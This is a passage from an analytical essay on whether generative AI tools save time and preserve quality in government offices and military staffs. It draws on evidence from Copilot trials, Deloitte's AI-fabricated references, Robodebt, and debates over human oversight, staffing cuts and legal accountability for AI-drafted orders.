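Such figures tend to grow as people repeat them. McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*, reports that Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 employees, who saved an average of 95 minutes on days they used it. IT Brew's *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* puts the saving at roughly eight hours a week, which assumes that everyone uses the tool on all five working days. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* uses its 43-minute figure to support a rollout to 505,000 people.

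Governments can still have good reason to buy the tools on weak evidence, because the tools are cheap. Australia's Treasury ran its own evaluation with 218 staff over 14 weeks, according to IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results*. The Treasury calculated that saving an official just 13 minutes a week would cover the cost of a licence, as iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* reports. It thought a saving of that size was likely but did not measure it. The British pensions department could have overstated its savings sevenfold and still met that standard. However, the calculation leaves out the harm from any mistake that gets through.

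### What assessors found in the work itself

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) studied the same product over the same months in more detail. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest to staff picked at random. For a week, users kept a diary of every task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks.

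Its analysts then adjusted the time savings, counting time as a loss if someone threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. The saving on drafting a document fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3, but the saving on editing fell from 1.7 hours to 0.4, and the saving on slides disappeared. The drafting result is fairly encouraging, because drafting is the use that matters most to a military staff.

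The department also watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
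| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users produced summaries that were better and took less time. Their slides took just over half the time but were far less accurate, a problem that a survey only about time saved would have missed. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although participants had reported in their diaries that it saved 0.6 hours on each data task. There were so few participants that differences in skill could explain much of this, and the department treats the sessions only as a supplement to the diaries. Copilot's 2024 models are also several generations old, and current ones handle data far better.

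However, a later study by the same department had similar findings. According to HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, staff who used Redbox, the department's own drafting tool, saved time on research but took longer over data analysis. The department has since moved towards tools for single jobs. One of them checks submissions, the papers that officials send to ministers. Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) quotes a view that this tool helps to prevent papers being returned for correction. Action officers in large headquarters would also be familiar with having papers returned.

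The Copilot evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive, though it collected little data on this. Colleagues without licences noticed no improvement. Some users spent the time on policy work, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk.

There is even less evidence on checking. Users spent less time on quality assurance in about half of the emails they wrote with Copilot. When asked whether they had seen false or misleading information presented as fact, 22 per cent said yes and 43 per cent said no. The department couldn't tell whether those who said no had seen none or had failed to notice it. In the Australian trial, 61 per cent of managers could not confidently identify Copilot's work, so they could not reliably direct their checking towards it.

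### Controlled studies in companies

Company researchers have been more willing to assign tools at random. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had GPT-4. On 18 tasks about developing and selling a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent higher.

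The researchers designed another problem so that the model would get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend a strategy from a spreadsheet and a set of interviews, and the interviews changed how the numbers should be interpreted. About 84 per cent of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. Graders rated the AI users' recommendations as better written and argued, even when they were wrong. A current model would probably solve that problem, but the experiment is still strong evidence for what the captains at Fort Polk called hidden confidence, because the researchers chose at random who had the model.

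A later experiment bears on staff size. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and other colleagues (2025) gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product problems to solve, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI came up with ideas about as good as those from pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a more even mixture.

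This experiment is better evidence for smaller staffs than Jensen and Strohmeyer's exercise, since it compares real people doing real work. But evaluators judged the ideas on paper after a single day, and the experiment didn't measure how well a second person catches the first one's mistakes.

The closest match to the government trials is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), in which Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues randomly gave Copilot to some of 7,137 workers at 66 companies. Their data came from the software, not from asking the workers. In the second half of the six-month experiment, people who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week, or 24 minutes a day. This is close to what British officials reported, so the survey results may be less inflated than the surveys' design would suggest. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells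 Copilot. The study found no change in the amount or mix of work that people did, and it didn't assess the quality of that work.

People can also be wrong about whether a tool saves time. In 2025 the research group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably speed such programmers up, but a staff that judges a tool by how fast it feels could still misjudge how much time it saves.

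### Profits and real tasks

McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share that has stopped growing. Even very small effects counted. But profit is a poor test of a drafting tool, even if the tool saves every office worker half an hour a day. A firm can write better reports and charge the same for them, or its workers can finish earlier, and few companies could trace a change in profit to faster email writing.

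Tests of whole assignments show quality more clearly. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings.

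The second weakness is serious for running estimates, because a commander needs a staff to pick out what matters. The models were also biased towards their own output, even over better work by people, so a headquarters that used a model to choose between the model's draft and a captain's might pick the worse one. Epoch is a single organisation with demanding standards, and a draft that falls short of them can still save an expert time. But its findings do mean that in late 2026 an expert still had to finish the work.

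### Deloitte's invented references

Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department shows what can happen when a draft is poorly finished. The department paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to review the computer system that applies penalties to jobseekers. The 237-page report passed through Deloitte, and the department accepted and published it in 2025.

Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then read Deloitte's report and noticed that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book whose title was well outside her field. He told the Associated Press he knew at once that either AI had invented the book or its existence had been kept remarkably secret. He found about 20 errors, including citations of works that didn't exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use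 of GPT-4o and cut the reference list from 141 items to 127. The firm also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

The human check here was ordinary professional review, first by the firm that signed the report and then by the client. Both had the authority to stop it and far more time than the three hours the brigade had to write its order. Anyone could have discovered that the books were missing with a library search. It isn't publicly known who read which pages, but both sides' approval of the references was nominal.

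The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge was less reassured, because some of the invented references had each been replaced by several real ones. He took this to mean that the original claims had never rested on any particular evidence. If he is right, removing the false references left unsupported claims in the report. A brigade would face the same problem if its staff removed an invented phase line from an order but kept the timings that the model had based on it.

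Software can now check whether a reference exists, but checking whether the source supports the claim is harder. Rudge noticed the book because he knew Crawford's work, just as the section chiefs at Fort Polk knew the real control measures.

### The human check in Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Two older scandals involved software simpler than a language model but much greater harm. Both show how little protection a human check can provide when it has to cover thousands of cases.

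Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. Her yearly income of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had truthfully reported earning nothing.

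Before the scheme, a compliance officer examined such a mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. From 2016, an automated system sent the letters and, if the recipient did not reply or could not find old payslips, calculated the debt from the average. In many cases no official reviewed the calculation before the demand went out, which left the alleged debtor to check it. At its height the system started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as officers had previously completed in a year. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

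Human review by ministers had failed before the software ran. The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 against the legality of this use of averaging. The proposal sent to ministers in 2015 left out averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary. Ministers could not have learned from it what they were approving, however carefully they read it. Officials wrote the proposal, so having a human author does not always prevent this kind of omission.

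From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. A civil servant reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that this official received no information about why the model had scored an application highly. The model used nationality as one factor.

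The reviewer therefore received a file and a warning, but no reason for the warning. She could look for something wrong, but she couldn't judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. Strict rules made the results worse, since a family with a small error in its paperwork might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for fraud or repayment, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was not the only cause, because the scandal began years before the authority introduced it, and human investigators ran some of the harshest fraud hunts.

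The Dutch arrangement is the more instructive of the two for a military staff, because few armies would send out orders that nobody had approved. An intelligence officer who sees an area marked as high risk, with no sensor report to support the mark, faces much the same problem as the Dutch reviewer. She can study the area carefully and still not know whether to trust the mark.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

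After such scandals, governments often promise that a person will make the final decision. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, thinks this can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials be free to override the software, and some required that officials' involvement be meaningful.

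Green argues that people are generally poor at telling which of an algorithm's recommendations are wrong, and that their corrections often make results less accurate. Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable without improving it. An agency that might have rejected the tool can adopt it because a person will supervise it, and when the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the supervisor.

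Massachusetts gave a ChatGPT assistant to about 40,000 state employees under a policy called "human at the helm". CBS News' *Massachusetts rolls out ChatGPT AI assistant for 40,000 government employees* reports that workers are responsible for the accuracy of what they produce with it and cannot blame ChatGPT for mistakes. The policy gives them a reason to check the assistant's output, but it neither gives them time to do so nor shows that they can.

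Green would require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show through research that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. An army that followed this approach would have to test whether its officers catch planted errors before it could cite their review as a safeguard.

One could reply to Green that Robodebt did its damage after the government had taken officials out of the process. Green can accept this, since he doesn't propose leaving the software unsupervised. He would rather an agency not use a tool whose safety depends on a kind of supervision that nobody has shown to work.

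Evidence from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, fits his argument less well. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers who received a computer score for the risk to each child. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records, whereas the Dutch reviewers had the file but didn't know what had triggered the alert.

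The Allegheny result suggests that Green's first claim is too general. Oversight can work when the reviewer has information of her own, and the brigade's logistics officer has such information as long as she still speaks to the battalions. But an agency cannot assume its reviewers resemble the hotline's workers, so the test Green proposes is still needed.

No one requires an army to prove that a commander can catch the errors in a tired captain's draft, and demanding that proof only for AI could keep a worse human process in place. This argument is weaker when many headquarters share the same software, because one fault can affect all of them at once, while a captain's bad habits affect only one.

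Whether a public review is warranted also depends on the stakes. Most of the policies Green studied concern decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or goes to prison. Requiring a review before a clerk may use AI to summarise a meeting would be excessive. An operations order is much closer to the cases he worries about, even though it looks like office work.

### From an office to a headquarters

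The office trials apply most directly to drafting, since annexes and warning orders, like ministerial papers, put known facts and a decision into a set format. Drafting kept nearly all of its reported saving after the trade department's adjustments. The limits probably carry over too. The Government Digital Service found that policy teams had trouble with Copilot when their sources contained conflicting opinions, which intelligence sections deal with every day.

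The hierarchy and the demands of the work also look similar to those of a division staff. In Japan, one minister has said that his staff draft his answers to parliament with Gennai, that other fact checks follow, and that he approves the final text, according to Digital Today's *Japan disaster minister reveals use of closed network AI Gennai*. Apolitical's *GENAI* explains that the answers must be accurate and consistent with earlier government statements, and that the deadline is usually tight. The Japanese survey measured the hours saved. A useful next step would be to count the errors that the fact-checkers find and those that members of parliament find afterwards.

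Superiors also affect whether people use the tools openly. Staff at the British trade department were less inclined to use Copilot if their managers were hesitant about it. In the Australian trial, uncertainty about whether to disclose use of Copilot was a barrier to using it. A junior officer who expects disapproval may use a model without saying so, and the commander would then not know whom to question about the draft.

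An error rate from a trial in a ministry is a poor guide to the reliability of a military draft based on reports that an enemy has tried to corrupt. Errors in office drafts mostly come from the model, the data or haste, whereas an enemy who uses decoys is trying to cause the most damaging errors possible.

Secrecy keeps many of the people who catch mistakes after approval from seeing the decisions. Rudge could find the invented book because the Australian government had published the report. Robodebt's victims knew their own wages and could take the government to court. An operations order on a classified network has few readers, and most are in a hurry to carry it out. Green's public review would be difficult for the same reason, although a legislature's defence committee or an inspector with a security clearance could do part of it.

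Feedback is also scarcer in war. A benefits office handles thousands of similar cases a week, yet Australia still took four years to stop Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme. A brigade that seizes only one defended crossing in a war has far fewer outcomes to learn from.

Armies have some advantages over a ministry. They can rehearse a plan against an opposing force that is trying to win, while most offices can't test a policy paper that way. The battalion commanders who repeat the order back also know their vehicles and how much fuel they have, as Rudge knew his colleague's books, and they read the order before anyone crosses the river.

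## Do AI advisers displace planners?

Battalion commanders and logistics officers can catch a bad order only if the army still employs them and they still know their jobs. AI could displace them in three ways. The army could abolish the logistics officer's post. It could keep the post but have her check fuel annexes instead of writing them. Or her work could stay much the same while the commander chose between options she had not helped shape. Any of these can happen without the others, and an army can also cut posts for reasons unrelated to AI.

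### Twenty people and two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, helped to develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition*, written for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, that the corps matched the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

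Probasco gives no source for the larger number and doesn't explain which aspect of performance the corps matched. The number probably covers the entire air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, not just the targeting cell inside it. The centre had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003). Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article written during the war, describes the cell as a 25-person team. Comparing the corps's cell with the 2003 cell would therefore give 20 people against 25.

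The operations centre did a lot of other work. In 30 days the coalition flew more than 41,000 sorties, including refuelling, transport and reconnaissance flights. Only 156 missions were against time-sensitive targets, which meant leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Another 686 were against mobile or otherwise important targets that the centre handled with the same tools. Together that is about 28 missions a day. The cell had to work with other planners in the centre before any attack went ahead, so counting only its 25 staff understates the labour involved. The right figure is somewhere between 25 and 2,000, and nobody seems to have published it.

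The ratio of 100 to 1 doesn't measure how much work Maven saved. The corps' 20 people had help, since at least 21 companies worked on the software and engineers from some of them sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The corps was also firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell had to weigh civilian deaths in a real war. Maven may still have saved a great deal of work, because without it soldiers had to collect the data, match munitions to targets and obtain permission by hand.

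Later writers have stated the claim more strongly. In 2026 CSET wrote that the job "had required a team of 2,000". Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that Maven let the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Probasco describes equal performance with fewer people, so the factor of 100 seems to be a ratio of headcounts misreported as a ratio of speeds.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

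In May 2025 Driscoll and George, the Army's civilian head and its top general, announced that they were eliminating 1,000 staff positions at the Army's own headquarters. In their *Letter to the Force* (2025), they explained that they wanted to fill combat units with soldiers, and they mentioned AI under a separate heading, as a way to speed up decisions in command posts. The Secretary of Defense also wanted AI-driven command and control in theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force*. The cuts and the software were therefore part of the same reform, but Driscoll and George didn't claim that the software would do the work of the 1,000 eliminated positions.

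In early 2026 the Army began a cut that affected planners more directly, shrinking several specialist officer fields, including strategy and simulations, some reportedly by as much as half (Military Times' *Army officer communities face cuts in service-wide restructuring* (2026)). The affected fields contain a couple of thousand officers, who have three years to move to another job or retire. The Army's personnel director attributed the change to a review of officer careers, the first since the early 2000s. He expected operations research to grow, partly because people with AI skills were emerging in it. Technology thus influenced which specialists the Army wanted, but that is different from software taking over a strategist's work.

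Civilians lost far more posts. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly 10 per cent of the total, and a watchdog found that it had failed to assess the impact (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). Without an assessment, nobody can say whether software took over the work, colleagues absorbed it or it stopped.

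In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to cut 20 per cent of their generals and admirals by 1 January, about 160 of some 800 positions. He called it "accountability and long overdue" (Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026)). Two months later, neither his office nor the services would discuss their progress (Myers' *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (2026)). Few generals draft annexes, so the cut is weak evidence about planners.

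None of these cuts is good evidence that AI has replaced staff officers. Staff shortages may instead be leading people to use AI. The Pentagon team that used GenAI.mil to write its report to Congress did so because it was short-handed.

### Earlier computers did not shrink headquarters

In the 2000s, headquarters added people as well as networks, digital maps and planning software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted authorised posts in three groups of headquarters. The geographic commands each cover a region of the world, and the functional commands cover worldwide tasks such as transport.

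| Headquarters | Earlier posts | Later posts | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Secretariat and Army Staff | 2,272 (2001) | 3,639 (2013) | 60% |
| Geographic combatant commands | about 6,700 (2001) | about 10,100 (2012) | about 50% |
| Functional combatant commands | 5,731 (2004) | 10,515 (2013) | 83% |

GAO's *Defense Headquarters* (2013) attributes the geographic commands' growth to two new commands and larger special operations staffs. Officials told GAO that new missions had driven the functional commands' growth. At the services' headquarters, they also mentioned reorganisations and work that had moved from contractors to civilian employees. Part of the growth therefore came from counting people who were already doing the work.

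Computers may have played no part in the growth of headquarters, which might have grown even more without them. But the record is evidence against the idea that a staff shrinks by itself once it can process information faster. Its superiors may ask for more work. If a paper takes ten hours instead of 20, but the commander wants 25 papers a month instead of ten, the monthly work rises from 200 hours to 250. In 2003 the bandwidth available to the air commander's forces in the Iraq war rose about sevenfold, while the staff of the operations centre nearly tripled.

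*Ten Years Observing Command And Control* says that many headquarters have more than doubled in size since about 2003, mostly for mistaken reasons. It argues that they are now well past their best size because larger staffs take longer to brief. If that is right, an army could cut some staff posts without any AI, and a successful cut after AI arrived would show only that the posts were unnecessary.

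Authorised posts can also be a poor guide to how many people a war requires. In late 2001, US Central Command had an authorised staff of 1,254 and quickly brought in 1,246 more people from across the military, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Task Force Smith*. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced a 15 per cent cut in headquarters staffs that year but quietly dropped it days later, when the war on terrorism began. A headquarters that looks smaller in peacetime because of AI may likewise grow again when a war begins.

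### What happens to the hours saved

The Pentagon's GenAI task force reports cutting a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 and a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. How much of one person's time this frees depends on how often the task comes up. Saving 85 hours once a year frees about 4 per cent, but saving 85 hours every month frees about half. MeriTalk's account of the figures gives no frequency for either task.

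It also gives no measure of quality and doesn't mention checking. If an official spent five minutes comparing each spot report with its sources, the saving would fall from 18.5 minutes to 13.5, which is still large. It would help to know what the remaining 15 hours of the cyber workflow consist of. If officers spend them all correcting the agent's output, their job has changed. The task force's leader said that the faster spot reports gave officials more time to coordinate their response, so the time saved there went into other work rather than into cutting posts.

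AI also creates work. A software executive gave MeriTalk the example of a system that combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployments to predict which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The prediction could be more highly classified than any of its sources, and someone on the staff has to notice this before sharing it. CSET's 2026 report predicts that, with AI, resupplying artillery ammunition and planning daily air missions will take fewer people, but it finds that much of the necessary data exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Until armies fix that, someone will have to spend part of the day converting data between formats.

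### Young workers in civilian jobs

Civilian employment records are better evidence of whether changes like these reduce the number of jobs, although economists disagree about what the records show. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their earlier paper, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

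The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in total headcount ("Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (HeadTopics, "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline", November 2026). Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

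The Canadian comparison matters because a weak economy hurts young applicants everywhere. If youth hiring fell by 20 per cent in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, AI would be an unlikely cause. If it fell by 20 per cent in exposed jobs and 5 per cent in the others, the 15-point difference would need another explanation, and AI would be one candidate among several. Interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in the technology industry could also hit exposed jobs harder.

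The French and American findings are more compatible than they first appear. When an employer stops recruiting juniors, the people it would have hired are harmed first, and its headcount can stay almost the same for a while because existing staff remain.

Unlike these employers, the US Army has its size set by Congress and has no shareholders who gain when a headquarters saves 85 hours, so the time saved may never lead to a lost post. But an army has to develop its majors from its own lieutenants, whereas a firm that stops training juniors can later hire experienced people from its competitors. An army that abolished a third of its junior staff posts in 2027 could therefore be short of good executive officers in the late 2030s.

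### Learning judgement by drafting

Junior officers learn to plan largely by writing parts of plans and having someone tell them what is wrong. In the river crossing plan, the executive officer found that the logistics annex put the fuel point on a road reserved for tanks. The captain who wrote it had to move the fuel point, and next time she will probably ask the operations section about roads before choosing one. When she becomes an executive officer, she will know where other people's annexes tend to go wrong. If software had written the annex, she could have blamed the software for the mistake and learned much less from it.

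The military depends heavily on learning on the job. Only about 43 per cent of the people in the 2003 air operations centre had formal training for their work there. The sergeant who supervised the centre's estimates of civilian harm said that on-the-job training was the only schooling available (Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*). If an AI agent had produced those estimates from the start, the next sergeant would have had nowhere to learn how to question them.

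AI can also replace conversations between junior and senior staff. According to MeriTalk, the Army's chatbot for recruiters reduces the demands on senior recruiters and station commanders, because newer recruiters ask the chatbot which waiver an applicant needs. This probably does little harm when the question is about a form. But a senior officer who hears fewer questions learns less about what junior officers don't understand, and in planning that could matter a lot.

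The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points is large, and the doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 examinations.

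The study was observational, however, so something other than lost skill may have contributed to the drop. Doctors carried out another 734 examinations with AI in the later period, which raised the total from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. With AI they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original rate. If lost skill were the only cause, one would expect doctors using AI to find adenomas at least as often as they did before its introduction. The study is a good reason to test for skill loss among planners, but it can't be used to estimate how large the loss would be.

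Research on pilots suggests which skills to test. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A planner who had relied on AI for years might similarly remember the format of an order but struggle to work out what should go in it.

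No published study appears to have measured officers' planning skill before and after routine use of AI. The nearest military evidence is the trainers' 2015 report that units had lost much of their ability to carry out the military decision-making process in detail. That loss happened before language models existed, so it shows that staffs can lose the skill but is not evidence about whether AI causes the loss.

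### Whose advice counts

There is even less evidence on influence, because headquarters don't usually record whose idea a plan was. In one arrangement, which Silver and colleagues call aggregation, people and AI reach separate judgements and the AI becomes a voting member with its own weight. In a group of five planners with equal votes, adding one AI with the same weight would cut each person's share from 20 per cent to about 17. If the AI had five votes, each planner's share would fall to 10 per cent, although all five would still have their posts.

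They also list a reduced reliance on individual expertise among the benefits of AI-generated courses of action. This helps a battalion whose planners are all new. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, which Silver and colleagues cite, below-average consultants improved by 43 per cent with AI and above-average ones by 17 per cent. At those rates, a planner who scored 6 without AI would score about 7 with it, and a colleague who scored 4 would score about 5.7. The commander gets better work from both, but the better planner stands out less and may find it harder to win an argument. The weaker planner may lose most of the improvement when the network goes down.

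### Using the time for practice

Supporters of AI have a good answer to the worry about skill. Silver and colleagues argue that AI frees people from sorting data so that they can think critically and creatively, and that it can play the enemy in a war game, which lets a staff get through more rounds. Drafting isn't always good training, since much of it is formatting and most practice orders are never tested against an opponent. In a war game, the captain might discover within an hour that the tanks cannot get past her fuel trucks. The brigade at Fort Polk did put some of the time it saved into war-gaming.

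Suppose AI saves a quarter of the working time of a four-officer section. The army can abolish one post, which leaves the other three officers as busy as before, or it can keep all four and give each about ten hours a week for war games and training. Richards and Arrington, in War on the Rocks, warn against turning savings directly into cuts for a related reason: the remaining work depends more on operational experience. Their smaller staff of experienced officers would still need somewhere for junior officers to gain that experience, and a headquarters that has cut most of its routine production has fewer places for them.

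As a precaution, each junior officer could occasionally write an annex without AI and then compare it with the AI's version. This would take fairly little effort, and it would give the officer practice and teach the staff something about the quality of both versions.

### The records that would settle it

The Army could answer most of these questions as it brings AI into its theatre, corps and division headquarters. If some received the tools a year before others, researchers could compare them:

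effect of AI = (change in headquarters with the tools) − (change in headquarters still waiting).

If average staff numbers fell from 400 to 360 in the headquarters that received AI advisers first and from 400 to 370 in those still waiting for them, AI would account for about ten posts per headquarters, and general cuts would explain the other 30. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so the Army should choose at random which headquarters receive the advisers first.

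| Question | What to record | What the usual figures miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are there fewer posts? | Everyone who works for the headquarters, including contractors and wartime reinforcements | People who do the work without an authorised post |
| Have tasks changed? | Hours spent drafting, checking and preparing data, and the number of products | Checking time and extra requests |
| Do planners have less influence? | Who proposed each option, which ones the commander saw and which one she chose | Ideas that disappeared before the briefing |
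| Are officers losing skill? | Yearly scores on a planning problem without AI, from graders who don't know which group an officer belongs to | Weaknesses that a good tool hides |

The planning test is the most urgent because nobody can go back and test how well an officer planned before she started using AI, whereas posts and working hours can often be reconstructed from old records. The Army still has thousands of captains and majors who learned to plan without AI, and it would need to test them before they have used it for years.

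## Who answers for an approved draft?

Suppose the commander at the river crossing signs an AI-drafted order, and her artillery kills civilians at a farm because the draft listed it as an enemy command post. Under Army doctrine, she answers to her superior for everything her brigade does, whatever the cause. A court would consider a narrower question, mainly what she knew and could have checked. A war crimes court would not take up a wrong fuel figure that only stranded the tanks.

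### The duties of people who plan and approve attacks

In international criminal law, *command responsibility* has a narrower meaning than in a staff manual. A commander is liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In 1946 the US Supreme Court let stand the death sentence of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was convicted on roughly this basis after his troops massacred civilians in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains a modern version of the rule, although the United States has not joined the court.

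The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI-drafted orders badly. Software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If a commander approves an AI-drafted strike on a farm that everyone on her staff honestly believes is a command post, there is no crime for her to prevent. Prosecutors could charge her over her own order, but attacking civilians is generally a war crime only if the attacker meant to do it or, on some readings, acted recklessly.

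The duty to take precautions is more relevant. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Because Article 57 includes planners, both the intelligence officer who validated the draft and the commander who signed it have this duty.

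| Who answers | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Her superior | Anything the unit does or fails to do |
| Commander or staff officer | A court martial | Neglecting a duty, such as a check that standing orders require |
| Commander or staff officer | A war crimes court | Planning or ordering an attack on civilians, with the necessary intent |
| Commander | A war crimes court | Ignoring subordinates' crimes that she knew or should have known about |
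| The state | Other states | An unlawful attack by its forces, even if no individual is guilty |

In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Reviews of the target missed the mistake because the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible, since another agency had given them wrong information. The United States still paid China compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. A commander who approved a strike based on AI-generated coordinates would probably be treated much like those leaders, unless she had reason to doubt the system.

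### How much a reasonable commander has to know

Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. In the Galić case (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal applied the standard of a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the available information. An AI recommendation is part of that information, but no court appears to have decided how far a commander may rely on one.

One view is that she may treat software like any other trusted source. Most commanders can't explain how a radar works, but they rely on it because engineers have tested it and operators know its limits. Britain's statement on ratifying Additional Protocol I offers some support, since it recognises that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them from all sources. On this view, she would need to know that the system had performed well in similar conditions, but not how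 it reached a particular answer.

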